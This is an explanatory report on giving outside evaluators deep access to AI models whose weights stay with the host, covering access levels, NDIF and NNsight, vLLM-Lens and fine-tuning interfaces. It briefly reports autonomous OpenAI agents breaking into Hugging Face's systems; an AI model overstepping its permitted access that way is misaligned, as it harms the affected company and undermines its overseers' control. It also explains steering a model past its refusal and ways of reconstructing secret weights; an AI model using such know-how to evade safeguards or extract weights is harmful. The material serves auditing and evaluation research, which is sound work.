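# Deep research access to AI models whose weights stay with the host

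## What deep access without the weights means

Deep access without the weights lets outsiders study the inner workings of an AI model without getting a copy of its weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large language model has many billions of them. Anyone who copies the files that store them and has the hardware can run the model. The host is the party whose machines hold the weights, usually the developer. The evaluator is the outside researcher, auditor or government institute that wants to study the model. The evaluator sends questions, code or training data to the host and gets results back.

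Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say a privacy problem exists whenever what the model's owner wants to keep private overlaps with what the evaluator requires for the job. The two overlap considerably. The owner wants to protect the weights, the architecture and any version of the model without safeguards, while the evaluator may need to see the model's internals, the probabilities it assigns to words, and the version without safeguards. Evaluators also have secrets, such as test questions that lose their value once a developer can train on them.

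In practice the owner mostly wins. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations still work from inputs and outputs alone. Even a serious incident need not change the terms. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the sole external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

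### A model small enough to work by hand

Current language models use an architecture called a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each list with information from other lists, and a small network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the final token's list determines the next token.

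In a real transformer, these lists contain thousands of numbers. A toy transformer could have lists of only two numbers and a vocabulary of only "Paris", "Rome" and "Sorry". In this example, its developer has trained it to refuse questions about geography. When a user asks for the capital of France, the last layer produces the list (1, 2). These two numbers are activations, the intermediate values that a model computes for a particular input. In this example, the first number tracks knowledge of the answer, and the second grows when the model is about to refuse.

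The final weights form a table with one row per token: (2, 0) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 2) for "Sorry". The model multiplies each row by the activations, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get raw scores, called logits, of 2, 1 and 4. To turn the logits into probabilities, it raises *e* to each one and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives about 11% for "Paris", 4% for "Rome" and 84% for "Sorry".

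An evaluator can do five things to this model. The simplest is to sample from it by asking the question and seeing which token comes out. If the host always picks the likeliest token, the evaluator sees "Sorry" every time and learns nothing about France. If the host picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, other answers sometimes appear, but estimating the 4% for "Rome" with a standard error of one percentage point takes roughly 400 samples.

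Reading the logits is quicker because one look gives all three probabilities exactly, which is why Bucknall and colleagues count logits among the things evaluators need. An evaluator who can read activations can also train a probe, a small classifier that detects some property from the activations alone. In the toy example, the test "is the second number above 1?" would detect refusals.

Writing means changing activations during a run, which researchers call an intervention. If the evaluator sets the second number to zero and lets the model finish, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probability of "Paris" becomes 67%. Adding the vector (0, −2) to the activations has the same effect and is called steering. Either way, the evaluator learns that the model already contained the answer.

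The evaluator can also compute gradients. If the score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Sorry", it equals twice the first activation minus twice the second. Its gradient is therefore (2, −2), meaning that a small increase in the first activation raises the score by twice that amount, and the same increase in the second lowers it by twice that amount. This is clear without calculus when there are only two activations, but in a real model the evaluator needs the gradient to find which of many thousands of values to change. Carrying the calculation back to the input shows which changes to the prompt would change those values.

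Training applies the same idea to the weights. The gradient of the score is (1, 2) for the "Paris" row and (−1, −2) for the "Sorry" row. Adding a quarter of the gradient to each row changes the rows to (2.25, 0.5) and (−0.25, 1.5), and the logits to 3.25, 1 and 2.75. "Paris" now leads with a probability of 58%. Unlike an intervention, which lasts for one run, this change stays in place for every later question.

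The change equals the column (0.25, 0, −0.25) multiplied by the row (1, 2), so the host could leave the original weights alone, store the column and row separately, and add their product whenever this evaluator's version runs. Such an add-on is called an adapter, and the common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), consists of such products. In this toy example, the adapter has five numbers instead of six. For a weight table of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter made of eight column-and-row pairs has 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full table.

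This access matters for elicitation, the effort to make a model show the full extent of a capability. An evaluator who only sampled the likeliest token might report that the toy model does not know the capital of France. Such a false negative would matter if the question were about nerve agents. Training can produce a false positive, because enough steps towards "Paris" would make even a model that had never learned the answer output "Paris". Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, counts as elicitation only if it draws out what the model already learned. Bucknall and Trager (2023) note in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that fine-tuning is most important for evaluation on this view. An evaluator therefore has to keep the training questions separate from the test questions.

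### Boxes, and why a list of permissions is better

The usual terms for access come from software testing. Black-box access means inputs and outputs only, grey-box access adds some internal values, and white-box access means everything, including the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) added a fourth term, de facto white-box access, which lets an evaluator run any analysis on the model indirectly but not copy its parameters. In the paper's comparison of evaluation techniques by level of access, de facto white-box access allows gradient-based attacks, attacks on internal representations, the study of internal mechanisms and fine-tuning. Full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the parameters, so on paper an evaluator loses no method by working without the weights.

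Papers that use these terms disagree about which operations belong at which level of access. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for the two highest levels. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) adopts the same four levels but labels fine-tuning tests "light-grey-box". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function (the score that training is meant to lower) as white-box. OpenAI, meanwhile, sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through an ordinary commercial interface.

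A host can allow one of these operations without the others, which is a problem for sorting access into levels. A fine-tuning customer can train a model without reading any activations. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can zero out a component without knowing the value it had, and can train a probe without seeing the exact activations it learns from. The host of the toy model could accept the instruction "set the second number to zero" and return only the new answer. Levels also reveal little about which model the evaluator gets. Charnock and colleagues class access to a model without its safety training as black-box, because the evaluator still sees only text. For elicitation, that version could easily be more useful than the logits of a model that refuses.

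In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) object to the phrase "spectrum of access" because it suggests that more access is more useful for every purpose. They also doubt that forms of access are separate at all, since a user who is allowed to see one part of a model may be able to recover another.

Goyal and colleagues have since measured how usefulness varies with access by training small neural networks to carry out simulated audits and varying how much of the audited model each network could read. When the task was to estimate whether a classifier treats two groups differently, extra internal layers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while extra queries could reduce it by up to 0.10. For lie detection in four open-weight language models, however, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average to a score on which 0.5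 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. On one kind of lie that the networks had not trained on, reading hidden layers made detection worse. The study did not test interventions on the audited models or fine-tuning of them, and its fairness audit used tiny classifiers with five input features. Still, the case in which more access hurt shows that usefulness does not always rise with access.

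Access levels are still useful as short labels in policy documents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without defining it, and Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels to give regulators, companies and evaluators terms for it. But describing an experiment well requires more detail, including which version of the model the evaluator had, which operations they could perform on which values, how many runs and days the host allowed, and what could leave the host's machines.

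### How the idea developed

The name "structured access" comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). At the time, people were debating which models and code developers should release and which they should hold back. Shevlane argued that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Releasing part of the information does not work as a safeguard, because users end up with either too little to run the model or enough to do whatever they like with it. Microsoft researchers had tried this with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but substitutes for that code were available online. A cloud service avoids this problem by letting people use the model without giving them a copy.

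Most of Shevlane's chapter concerns ordinary users, but it also sketches an arrangement for research. An outside researcher uploads a tool that automates an interpretability analysis (a study of how the model works inside), and the developer runs it on the model and returns the results. Shevlane left open how deep the analysis could go before the results revealed too much.

Bucknall and Trager then studied what access researchers would need by classifying 66 AI safety papers and interviewing 12 researchers. In 32 of the papers, the researchers or their organisation had built the model, and 22 papers used openly available models. Only six relied on an application programming interface (API), the channel through which a program queries a hosted model, and none of those six was among the 25 interpretability papers. The sample leans towards insiders because the search began with the publications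 of five AI organisations. The interviews were still consistent with these counts, as seven researchers, all from universities, said that access largely decided which projects they took on.

The interviewees disagreed about whether interpretability research could be done through an interface. One thought that researchers could map where in a model something happens without learning the underlying numbers. Another objected that even this would reveal how many components the model has and how large they are. Bucknall and Trager accordingly recommended a modest "research API". Its core was logits, choice of sampling method, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and better information about all of them. It did not include reading and writing activations, which interpretability depends on.

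Casper and colleagues argued for more than black-box access. A black-box test can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but it can't prove that a fault is absent, because there are far too many inputs to try. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its user's politics. Black-box access only lets the auditor collect examples of the model behaving well. An auditor who can see the model's activations can also check whether a classifier can use them to tell a conservative user from a liberal one. If no classifier can, that is better evidence that the model doesn't pander than any number of transcripts.

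It is better evidence, but not proof, because a classifier may fail only because it is weak. The paper acknowledges that interpretability methods are imperfect and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with gradient-based ones. Its case rests as much on the range of attacks as on their strength. For example, a search guided by gradients finds gibberish strings that break a model but that no human tester would think to type. Charnock and colleagues cite later experiments in which attacks on a model's internals exposed capabilities that prompting had missed.

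Casper and colleagues proposed a technical and a physical way to address the developers' worry, both backed by confidentiality agreements. The technical one is a research API. In one variant, the evaluator writes and debugs the analysis on a mock model and mock data, then submits the code to run on the real model and data. The physical one is to have the evaluator work in a secure room at the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible".

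Under either route, keeping the weights file with the host does not by itself make a model safe. Casper and colleagues warn that an outsider may be able to reconstruct the parameters from certain products of weights and activations, though sharing a few weights may be harmless. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) discusses a hardware approach that uses enclaves, isolated environments whose memory even the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read. An evaluator could test a model inside an enclave without seeing the unencrypted weights.

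The designs that follow from these proposals fall into four families.

| Design family | Who holds the weights | Who writes the code | Where it runs | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services that run a researcher's code inside a hosted model | The host | The researcher | The host's machines | The values the code asks for, within the host's limits |
| Fine-tuning interfaces | The host | The researcher supplies data and sometimes the loss function; the host supplies the rest | The host's machines | Training scores, answers from the tuned model and, in some designs, the adapter |
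| Developer-run programmes and on-site rooms | The developer | The evaluator, the developer's staff or both | The developer's servers or premises | Results and notes that the developer has cleared |
| Hardware enclaves | The developer, which sends them into the enclave encrypted | The evaluator, within rules both sides accept | Isolated memory on the developer's or a third party's machine | The agreed results, with a signed hardware report of which code ran |

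## Services that run a researcher's code inside a hosted model

Casper and colleagues proposed that an evaluator could write an analysis and have the host run it on the real model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with money from the US National Science Foundation, already works this way. Researchers use it through NNsight, a free extension of PyTorch, a popular Python library for building neural networks. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design of both.

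The NDIF team built the service because large models are hard to run, even when their weights are public. The team collected 184 papers on the internals of open-weight transformers from the citations of one survey. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. In 2019 and 2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, are public but take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than one graphics processor (GPU) can hold. NDIF keeps models like this loaded so that many researchers can use the same copy.

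Since NDIF hosts open-weight models, nobody needs to steal weights through it, and its design has never had to withstand a serious attempt.

### One experiment from start to finish

One of the paper's examples gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the". In each layer of this model, the small network that transforms each token's list first expands it into a longer list and then shrinks it again. The entries of the longer list are called neurons. The experiment sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16 to the value 10 at the last token of the prompt, which makes the model reverse the meaning of its answer and produce "lie", for example, instead of "truth". A version that returns only the next token takes three lines once the model has a name, here `lm`:

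```
with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    token = lm.lm_head.output[0][-1].argmax(dim=-1).save()
```

The first line opens a tracing context, a block of code that NNsight captures instead of running immediately. The setting `remote=True` sends the block to NDIF. Without it, the same code runs on the researcher's own machine, which is useful for testing an experiment on a small model first. In the second line, `down_proj` is the step that shrinks the longer list, so its input is the neurons, and −1 means the last token. The third line finds the highest logit and marks the result for return.

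The researcher's computer doesn't need the weights. NNsight uses the model's configuration file to build a "meta" version of the model, which has the names and shapes of all the parts but no weights. It can also test the code on fake values that have a shape but no content. This catches some mistakes, such as a neuron number that is too high, before the researcher sends the request.

In the 2024 design, NNsight then turned the block into an intervention graph. A model's computation is a graph in which arrows lead from each value to the operations that use it and from each operation to the value it produces. The experiment is a second, smaller graph, and two kinds of arrow connect it to the first. A getter carries a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter carries one the other way. In the example, a getter fetches the input of `down_proj`, the experiment overwrites three entries,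 and a setter puts the list back. Another getter later fetches the logits.

The combined graph must not contain a cycle, because a value in a cycle would depend on itself. For example, a researcher cannot set the neurons in layer 16 to a number computed from the final logits of the same run, since those logits depend on the neurons. Formally, for any getter from a model value *v* to an experiment operation *a′* and any setter from an experiment value *v′* to a model operation *a*, no path may lead from *a* to *v* or from *v′* to *a′*. Applied to the whole example at once, this rule would forbid reading the logits, because they come after the neurons that the experiment changed. The rule therefore makes sense only for one edit at a time, with changing the neurons and reading the logits treated as separate edits.

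NNsight sent the finished graph as JSON to NDIF's web server, which queued it for the right model. NDIF splits very large models into shards, each holding a slice of the weights on its own GPUs. The first shard received the graph and passed it to the others, and the run began once they all had it.

The experiment and the model then run together, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call interleaving. PyTorch lets programmers attach small functions, called hooks, to any part of a model, and runs each hook whenever the model reaches that part. In the example, the model computes everything up to the neurons of layer 16 as usual. A hook then overwrites the values of three of them, the remaining layers use the changed values, and a second hook picks the most likely token. If the values an experiment needs are spread over several shards, NDIF combines them first and splits them again afterwards.

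During the run, NDIF deleted each of the experiment's intermediate values as soon as no later step needed it. Calling `.save()` on a value added a step that never released it, which kept the value until the end. The first shard then put the saved values into storage, and the researcher's computer downloaded them. In this example, the computer received a single number, the chosen token's position in the vocabulary.

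The same mechanism can do much more than set neurons. The 2024 version supported gradients, training loops and all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on tensors (arrays of numbers). In another example from the paper, the model receives the prompts "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of" together. The code copies one token's activations from the first prompt into the second, and the model then places the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The copied activations never leave the server. Researchers use this kind of copying, called activation patching, to find where a model stores a piece of information.

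### Python code has replaced the graph

NDIF's *nnsight* library now runs a researcher's code alongside the model instead of recording it as a list of operations. According to the package page for version 0.6.2, the library captures the source code of the tracing block and runs it in a worker thread. When the code needs a layer's output, the thread waits until the model has computed it. A hook then passes the actual tensor to the thread, and the model pauses until the thread needs another value or finishes. Because the code works with actual values instead of placeholders, an ordinary Python `if` can depend on an activation.

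The ban on cycles is now a rule that code within a block must access layers in the order the model runs them. According to NNsight's guide for AI coding agents, code that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 in the same block fails because layer 2 has already run. A researcher who wants to feed something computed from the final output into an early layer has to run the model again. The guide recommends grouping such runs into a session, which goes to NDIF as one request and waits in the queue once. Later runs in a session can use values from earlier ones without sending them to the researcher and back.

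NNsight at one point sent code to the server as bytecode, the compiled form of a Python program. It then switched to source code so that the researcher and the server could use different versions of Python, according to a review of the change in NNsight's code repository. NDIF's documentation for version 0.5.14, from January 2026, includes a "Python Module Whitelist" for remote execution. Such a whitelist names the modules, or libraries, that submitted code may use.

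The newer design also has a second way for data to leave the server. Results come back through `.save()`, but anything the code prints during a remote run reaches the researcher as a log message. A host that wants to restrict what leaves its machines would have to control both.

### What NDIF offers now

NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and uses nodes with Nvidia H200 and A40 GPUs, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The service is free for research and education, but users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Researchers elsewhere can install the software on their own hardware. People who would rather not write code can run experiments from a browser with a web application called Workbench.

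The available models change, so NNsight has a command that lists the current ones, and NDIF maintains a status page. The documentation's remote examples use Llama 3.1 8B. NDIF ran a pilot programme in 2024 with the 405-billion-parameter version.

eDIF, a compatible European service, uses the NNsight interface and runs on a cluster at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Sixteen researchers tried it in a pilot study, on models ranging from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The eDIF team reported that the platform was stable overall, but that some runs were interrupted and activations downloaded slowly. Researchers can partly avoid the slow downloads by doing more of their analysis on the server and downloading only the result.

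### Three other designs

Garçon is Anthropic's internal system for inspecting and modifying large models on a remote cluster. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, researchers can attach any code they like to the model. This gives them the same freedom as working on a local model, but it also makes co-tenancy (several users' experiments sharing one running copy of a model) unsafe, so each researcher needs a separate copy. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, ten researchers would need about 8.1 terabytes of GPU memory for weights, instead of 0.81 for one shared copy. A wealthy developer may pay for that memory for its own staff, whom it already trusts with the model, but the expense would be harder to justify for a large group of outsiders.

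Petals, an open-source system, solves the sharing problem by keeping the researcher's code off the servers. Volunteers each host some of a model's layers, and a prompt passes from one volunteer's machine to the next. To change the activations after layer 16, a researcher has the servers run the model through that layer, downloads the hidden states (the lists of activations passed between layers), edits them and sends them back for the remaining layers. The servers run only ordinary model code, so one user's experiment cannot interfere with another's.

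This approach generates a lot of network traffic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden state after one layer is 4,096 numbers per token, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. A thousand-token prompt therefore requires sending about 8 megabytes in each direction for every layer the researcher edits, even though the answer to the research question may be a single token. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found Petals about as fast as NDIF for ordinary use but much slower for interventions.

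Petals would also be a poor choice for a model whose weights must stay secret, because volunteers hold the weights of the layers they serve. The researcher's computer needs some weights too, to turn tokens into vectors and final hidden states into probabilities. A company could run a private version of Petals on its own machines, but users would still receive raw activations whenever they intervened.

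The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has released a third design called vLLM-Lens. It is a small plugin for vLLM, a popular program for running language models quickly. vLLM is fast partly because it processes tokens from many requests in one forward pass (one run through the layers) and updates this batch as requests arrive and finish. By itself, vLLM gives users only black-box access. With the plugin, users can also ask for activations or supply a steering vector in the same part of a request where they set the temperature (the randomness of the sampling).

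The plugin hooks into vLLM at three points. When a request arrives, it extracts the additional instructions, installs hooks in the model if they are missing, and sends any steering vectors to the worker programs, usually one per GPU. During the forward pass, it must match activations to requests, because the hooks receive the tokens of all requests in one long table. vLLM already records where each request starts. If three requests contribute five, three and four tokens, the second request has rows 6 to 8, and its steering vector changes only those rows. When the answer is finished, the plugin collects the requested activations, discards any extras that vLLM computed by working ahead, and returns the rest with the text.

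This bookkeeping lets different experiments share a batch. One request can use a probe to look for signs of deception while another steers the model and a third contains only a question. AISI has used the plugin to test lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters that was spread over four machines.

In return, vLLM-Lens supports fewer kinds of experiment than NNsight. It works only with the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The three-neuron experiment would need an additional hook, because those neurons are inside a layer. The plugin's developers say that coding agents can add hooks fairly easily, and are working on an interface in the style of Garçon. NNsight can now attach a packaged experiment to a vLLM request, according to NDIF's documentation for version 0.5.14. If several GPUs share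 a layer, each one gathers the complete values, runs the same experiment code and splits the values up again.

### What co-tenancy protects

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe co-tenancy on NDIF as safe because interleaving leaves the model's original computation unchanged, users work with a copy of the parameters and cannot access the originals directly, and only people authorised by the model's provider can use the model. These reasons address different dangers, and none would do much to prevent theft.

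The first protects users from each other's mistakes. NNsight removes its hooks after every run, so one researcher's changes to the model do not affect the next researcher's run. The risk was also limited in 2024 because users took turns. The paper's main text says that researchers share models "concurrently", but its appendix says that NDIF supported only "sequential co-tenancy", in which the model stays loaded and requests run one after another. NDIF planned to run several users' experiments in the same forward pass later. This requires the kind of bookkeeping that vLLM-Lens does, and a mistake in it could apply one user's steering vector to another user's prompt without either of them noticing.

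The second reason is that an experiment may change the weights, and if it changes only a copy, the original is intact for the next user. A complete copy for each user would defeat the purpose of sharing, so NDIF presumably copies only the pieces that an experiment touches. Copying protects the weights from damage, but users can still read them because a copy contains the same numbers as the original. On the project's website, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list access to model parameters among NNsight's main features, which is reasonable when the parameters are public.

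Blocking direct access to the parameters would not be enough to keep them secret either. NNsight lets researchers apply any part of the model to inputs of their choice, which helps them see what the model would predict after each layer. In the toy transformer from the previous section, a researcher could get the two columns of the weight table by applying the last step to the activations (1, 0), which gives 2, 1 and 0, and then to (0, 1), which gives 0, 0 and 2.

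The third reason, authorisation, depends on Hugging Face, where a user must download the model's meta version before sending a request. The provider decides who may download it. This controls who can use the model but not what they can take from it. The meta version also shows the user the number and size of the model's layers, which the owner of a closed model may want to hide.

The change from graphs to Python code also makes NDIF harder to share safely. A graph of known tensor operations is fairly easy to police because the server can in principle check each operation before running it. A Python program is much harder to check because it can build its next instruction while it runs. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrasted NDIF with Garçon, which they considered unsafe to share because users could run arbitrary code. By that reasoning, NDIF is now safe to share only if something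 on the server restricts what submitted code can do.

The module whitelist, one such restriction, would be weak on its own because Python code can often reach parts of the system through objects it already has, without importing anything. Services usually run each untrusted program in its own isolated process or virtual machine, but that is awkward here because the code has to work on values in the memory of a running model that all users share. The evaluation in the 2024 paper measures how long models take to load and experiments take to run, but does not test what a hostile user could do.

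These gaps matter little to researchers studying open models, because anyone can already download the weights and the worst likely outcomes are a crashed server or a spoiled experiment. If the model's weights are secret, the same gaps could let someone steal them.

### Could a company host a closed model this way?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name the lack of access to proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude as a key limitation of their work. They say that they designed their system with companies' need for secrecy in mind, that companies could feasibly support it, and that commercial providers should consider adopting it. NDIF's website still contrasts the service with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which it describes as giving only black-box access.

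In a July 2024 memo, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, project leader David Bau describes the service for open models as a pilot for standards that could later support safety audits of closed ones. In his plan, several organisations would run compatible services. Some would specialise in protecting closed weights, and others would be neutral hosts with no stake in competition between developers. A neutral host could also help businesses that customise models, since they may not want to hand their training data to a developer that competes with them.

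To prevent theft, Bau proposes contracts that forbid it and limits on how much data can leave. The limits rely on the model's size. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the host let all users together download 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model would take at least 200 days. Bau expects that under realistic limits, copying it would take many months or years of everyone's combined downloads, and that a watchful host would notice.

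This is a plausible defence against copying the complete file, but the memo presents it as a plan and reports no tests. It gives less protection to smaller secrets, such as the architecture or a single valuable layer. Whether a thief could do damage with much less than the full model is a separate question about extraction.

The plan also depends on researchers needing only small downloads. Bau argues that these are enough because NNsight lets researchers do their analysis on the server, as in the three-neuron experiment, which returns one number. That works only if the host runs fairly unrestricted code from outsiders right next to the weights. A host could instead accept only a short menu of instructions, as vLLM-Lens does, and have much less code to worry about. But researchers would then have to download raw activations and analyse them elsewhere, so the host would have to loosen the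 limit on downloads. A company choosing between the two designs would have to decide whether it could better control the risk from outside code or from larger downloads.

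## Interfaces for fine-tuning a model that stays with its host

Fine-tuning interfaces let outsiders change a model without running their code next to its weights. The user supplies data or instructions and gets back mostly scores and text. Companies sell this access in two forms. In a managed job, the user uploads data and later receives an endpoint, an address for sending questions to the tuned model. In a low-level training interface, the user writes the training loop and the host carries out each step.

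### Managed jobs

A managed job begins with a file of examples, usually prompts paired with the answers the model should give. The user sends a request that names the file and the model to train. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the reply gives the job's status and, once training is complete, the name of the tuned model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar procedure, which users can start from a web console or a program.

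The user sends nothing during the training steps. In each step, the host runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss. For supervised training, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers, the loss is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The toy transformer gave "Paris" a probability of about 11%, so its loss on that answer is 2.17. The host then computes the gradient and adjusts the weights being trained to lower the loss. The user sees at most summary figures such as the average loss, which researchers have also used to search for attacks.

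Google Cloud describes the result of fine-tuning as a new model that combines newly learned parameters with the original ones. The user can query this model but doesn't receive the parameters.

Supervised training requires someone to write the right answers, which is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find software flaws that nobody has found yet. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own attempts. OpenAI began selling it as a managed job in May 2025 for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*, the user uploads prompts and sets up a grader, which scores answers by the user's criteria. In each step, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the host updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

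OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini only to verified organisations and charged $100 per hour of active training, according to Techzine's *OpenAI opens the door to reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini*. Organisations that shared their training data with OpenAI paid half, so an evaluator who wanted to keep test questions secret would have had to pay full price.

### One training step on Tinker

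Tinker is a low-level interface from Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The user's program runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU and asks the host for one operation at a time. A supervised training step takes two calls:

```
result = client.forward_backward(batch, "cross_entropy").result()
client.optim_step(types.AdamParams(learning_rate=1e-4)).result()
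```

The batch contains the input tokens, the target tokens the model should predict, and a weight for each target. The weight is normally 1 for tokens in the answer and 0 for tokens in the question, so that the model learns only from the answer. In the first call, the host runs the model and computes the loss and its gradient. It returns the total loss and each target token's log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the toy model's target is "Paris", the log-probability is −2.17 and the loss is 2.17.

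In the second call, the host uses the gradient to change the adapter's weights. Adam is a standard rule for turning gradients into weight changes, and the learning rate controls how large those changes are.

Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient*, the reference page for these calls, also lists gradients among the results of the first call. However, the lab's *Tinker Documentation* specifies only log-probabilities and summary losses as outputs for the built-in losses. The difference would matter to a host with secret weights, because gradients can reveal much more about a model than the probability of one token.

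After any step, the user can sample from the partly trained model, change the data or stop. This helps an evaluator judge whether training is drawing out an existing capability or teaching a new one. If a skill appears after ten steps on a few examples, the model probably had it already, while a skill that needs thousands of steps on a textbook's worth of answers may be new. With a managed job that reports only at the end, the evaluator couldn't see when the skill appeared.

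After training, the user can keep the tuned model on Tinker or export the trained weights. Exporting makes sense because most of Tinker's models have public weights. For a closed model, an exported adapter would be of little use by itself, because the evaluator would need the base model to run it. The adapter's shape would also reveal the width of the layers it fits.

### How adapters let many users share one model

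Tinker trains LoRA adapters, like the one in the toy example, instead of the full model. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, with *n* rows and *n* columns, the tuned model uses

*W′* = *W* + *BA*,

where *B* has *n* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns. The number *r*, called the adapter's rank, is the number of column-and-row pairs.

An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67,108,864 weights. With a rank of 16, *B* and *A* have 131,072 weights each, so the adapter has 262,144, or one for every 256 in the original matrix. At two bytes per weight, the matrix takes about 134 megabytes and the adapter about half a megabyte.

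The savings grow with the number of users. Suppose a model consists of 500 such matrices, which take up about 67 gigabytes, and 100 users each want their own version. Storing 100 full copies would take about 6.7 terabytes. Storing one base model and 100 adapters would take about 93 gigabytes, including 26 for the adapters.

The host can also share most of the computation across users. For a list of activations *x*, the tuned matrix gives *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*). The host can multiply activations from many users by *W* together and then add each user's own *B*(*Ax*). Computing *B*(*Ax*) takes about 262,000 multiplications per token for each matrix, compared with 67 million for *Wx*. Training also takes less memory, because Adam keeps running averages for every weight it trains, and an adapter has far fewer weights to train.

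Tinker's default rank in late 2025 was 32 and its maximum was 128. Thinking Machines Lab says LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning and for supervised training on small datasets, but worse on large ones. As a very rough guide, the adapter should have at least as many weights as the training answers have tokens. In the example with 500 matrices, the rank-16 adapters have 131 million weights in total, enough for around 131 million answer tokens.

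Most attempts to draw out an existing capability use far less data than that. An evaluator testing what an attacker could teach a model with billions of tokens of specialist text would need full fine-tuning, because LoRA could make the model look safer than it is. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* announces a public preview of a competing service that offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning, also for open-weight models.

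### What a user can train the model to do

For reinforcement learning on Tinker, the user's program samples answers from the current model and scores them on the user's machine. It can check answers against a secret answer key or run code the model wrote. It then usually subtracts the average score from each answer's score to get the answer's advantage, which is positive for better-than-average answers and negative for worse ones. The program sends the host each answer's tokens and advantage, along with the log-probabilities the model gave those tokens when it wrote the answer.

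The host needs these old log-probabilities because the model may have changed slightly since it sampled the tokens, and because the sampling and training programs don't always compute the same values. The host multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. If a token had a probability of 0.20 when the model sampled it and now has 0.25, the ratio is 1.25, so a token with an advantage of 0.5 adds 0.625 to the total that training is meant to raise.

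Tinker also accepts losses that the user defines. Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the capital of France, where the loss compares the four answer letters and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. An evaluator could similarly train the toy transformer to prefer "Paris" to "Rome" without teaching it to refuse less.

To do this, the evaluator first asks the host for the two log-probabilities, which are −2.17 for "Paris" and −3.17 for "Rome". The evaluator's own computer works out that "Paris" has 73% of the probability that the two cities share. The custom loss is the negative logarithm of that share, about 0.31. The computer then calculates how the loss changes with each log-probability and gets −0.269 for "Paris" and 0.269 for "Rome". It sends these two numbers to the host, which uses them as fixed multipliers in a simpler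 loss:

−0.269 × log *p*(Paris) + 0.269 × log *p*(Rome)

This loss has a different value from the custom loss but the same gradient at the current weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of the custom loss is a sum with one term for each log-probability. Each term is how much the loss changes with that log-probability times how much that log-probability changes with the weights. The user can calculate the first factor without seeing the weights, and the host can calculate the second without seeing the loss function. In the toy model, the resulting update raises the logit of "Paris", lowers that of "Rome" and leaves that of "Sorry" unchanged.

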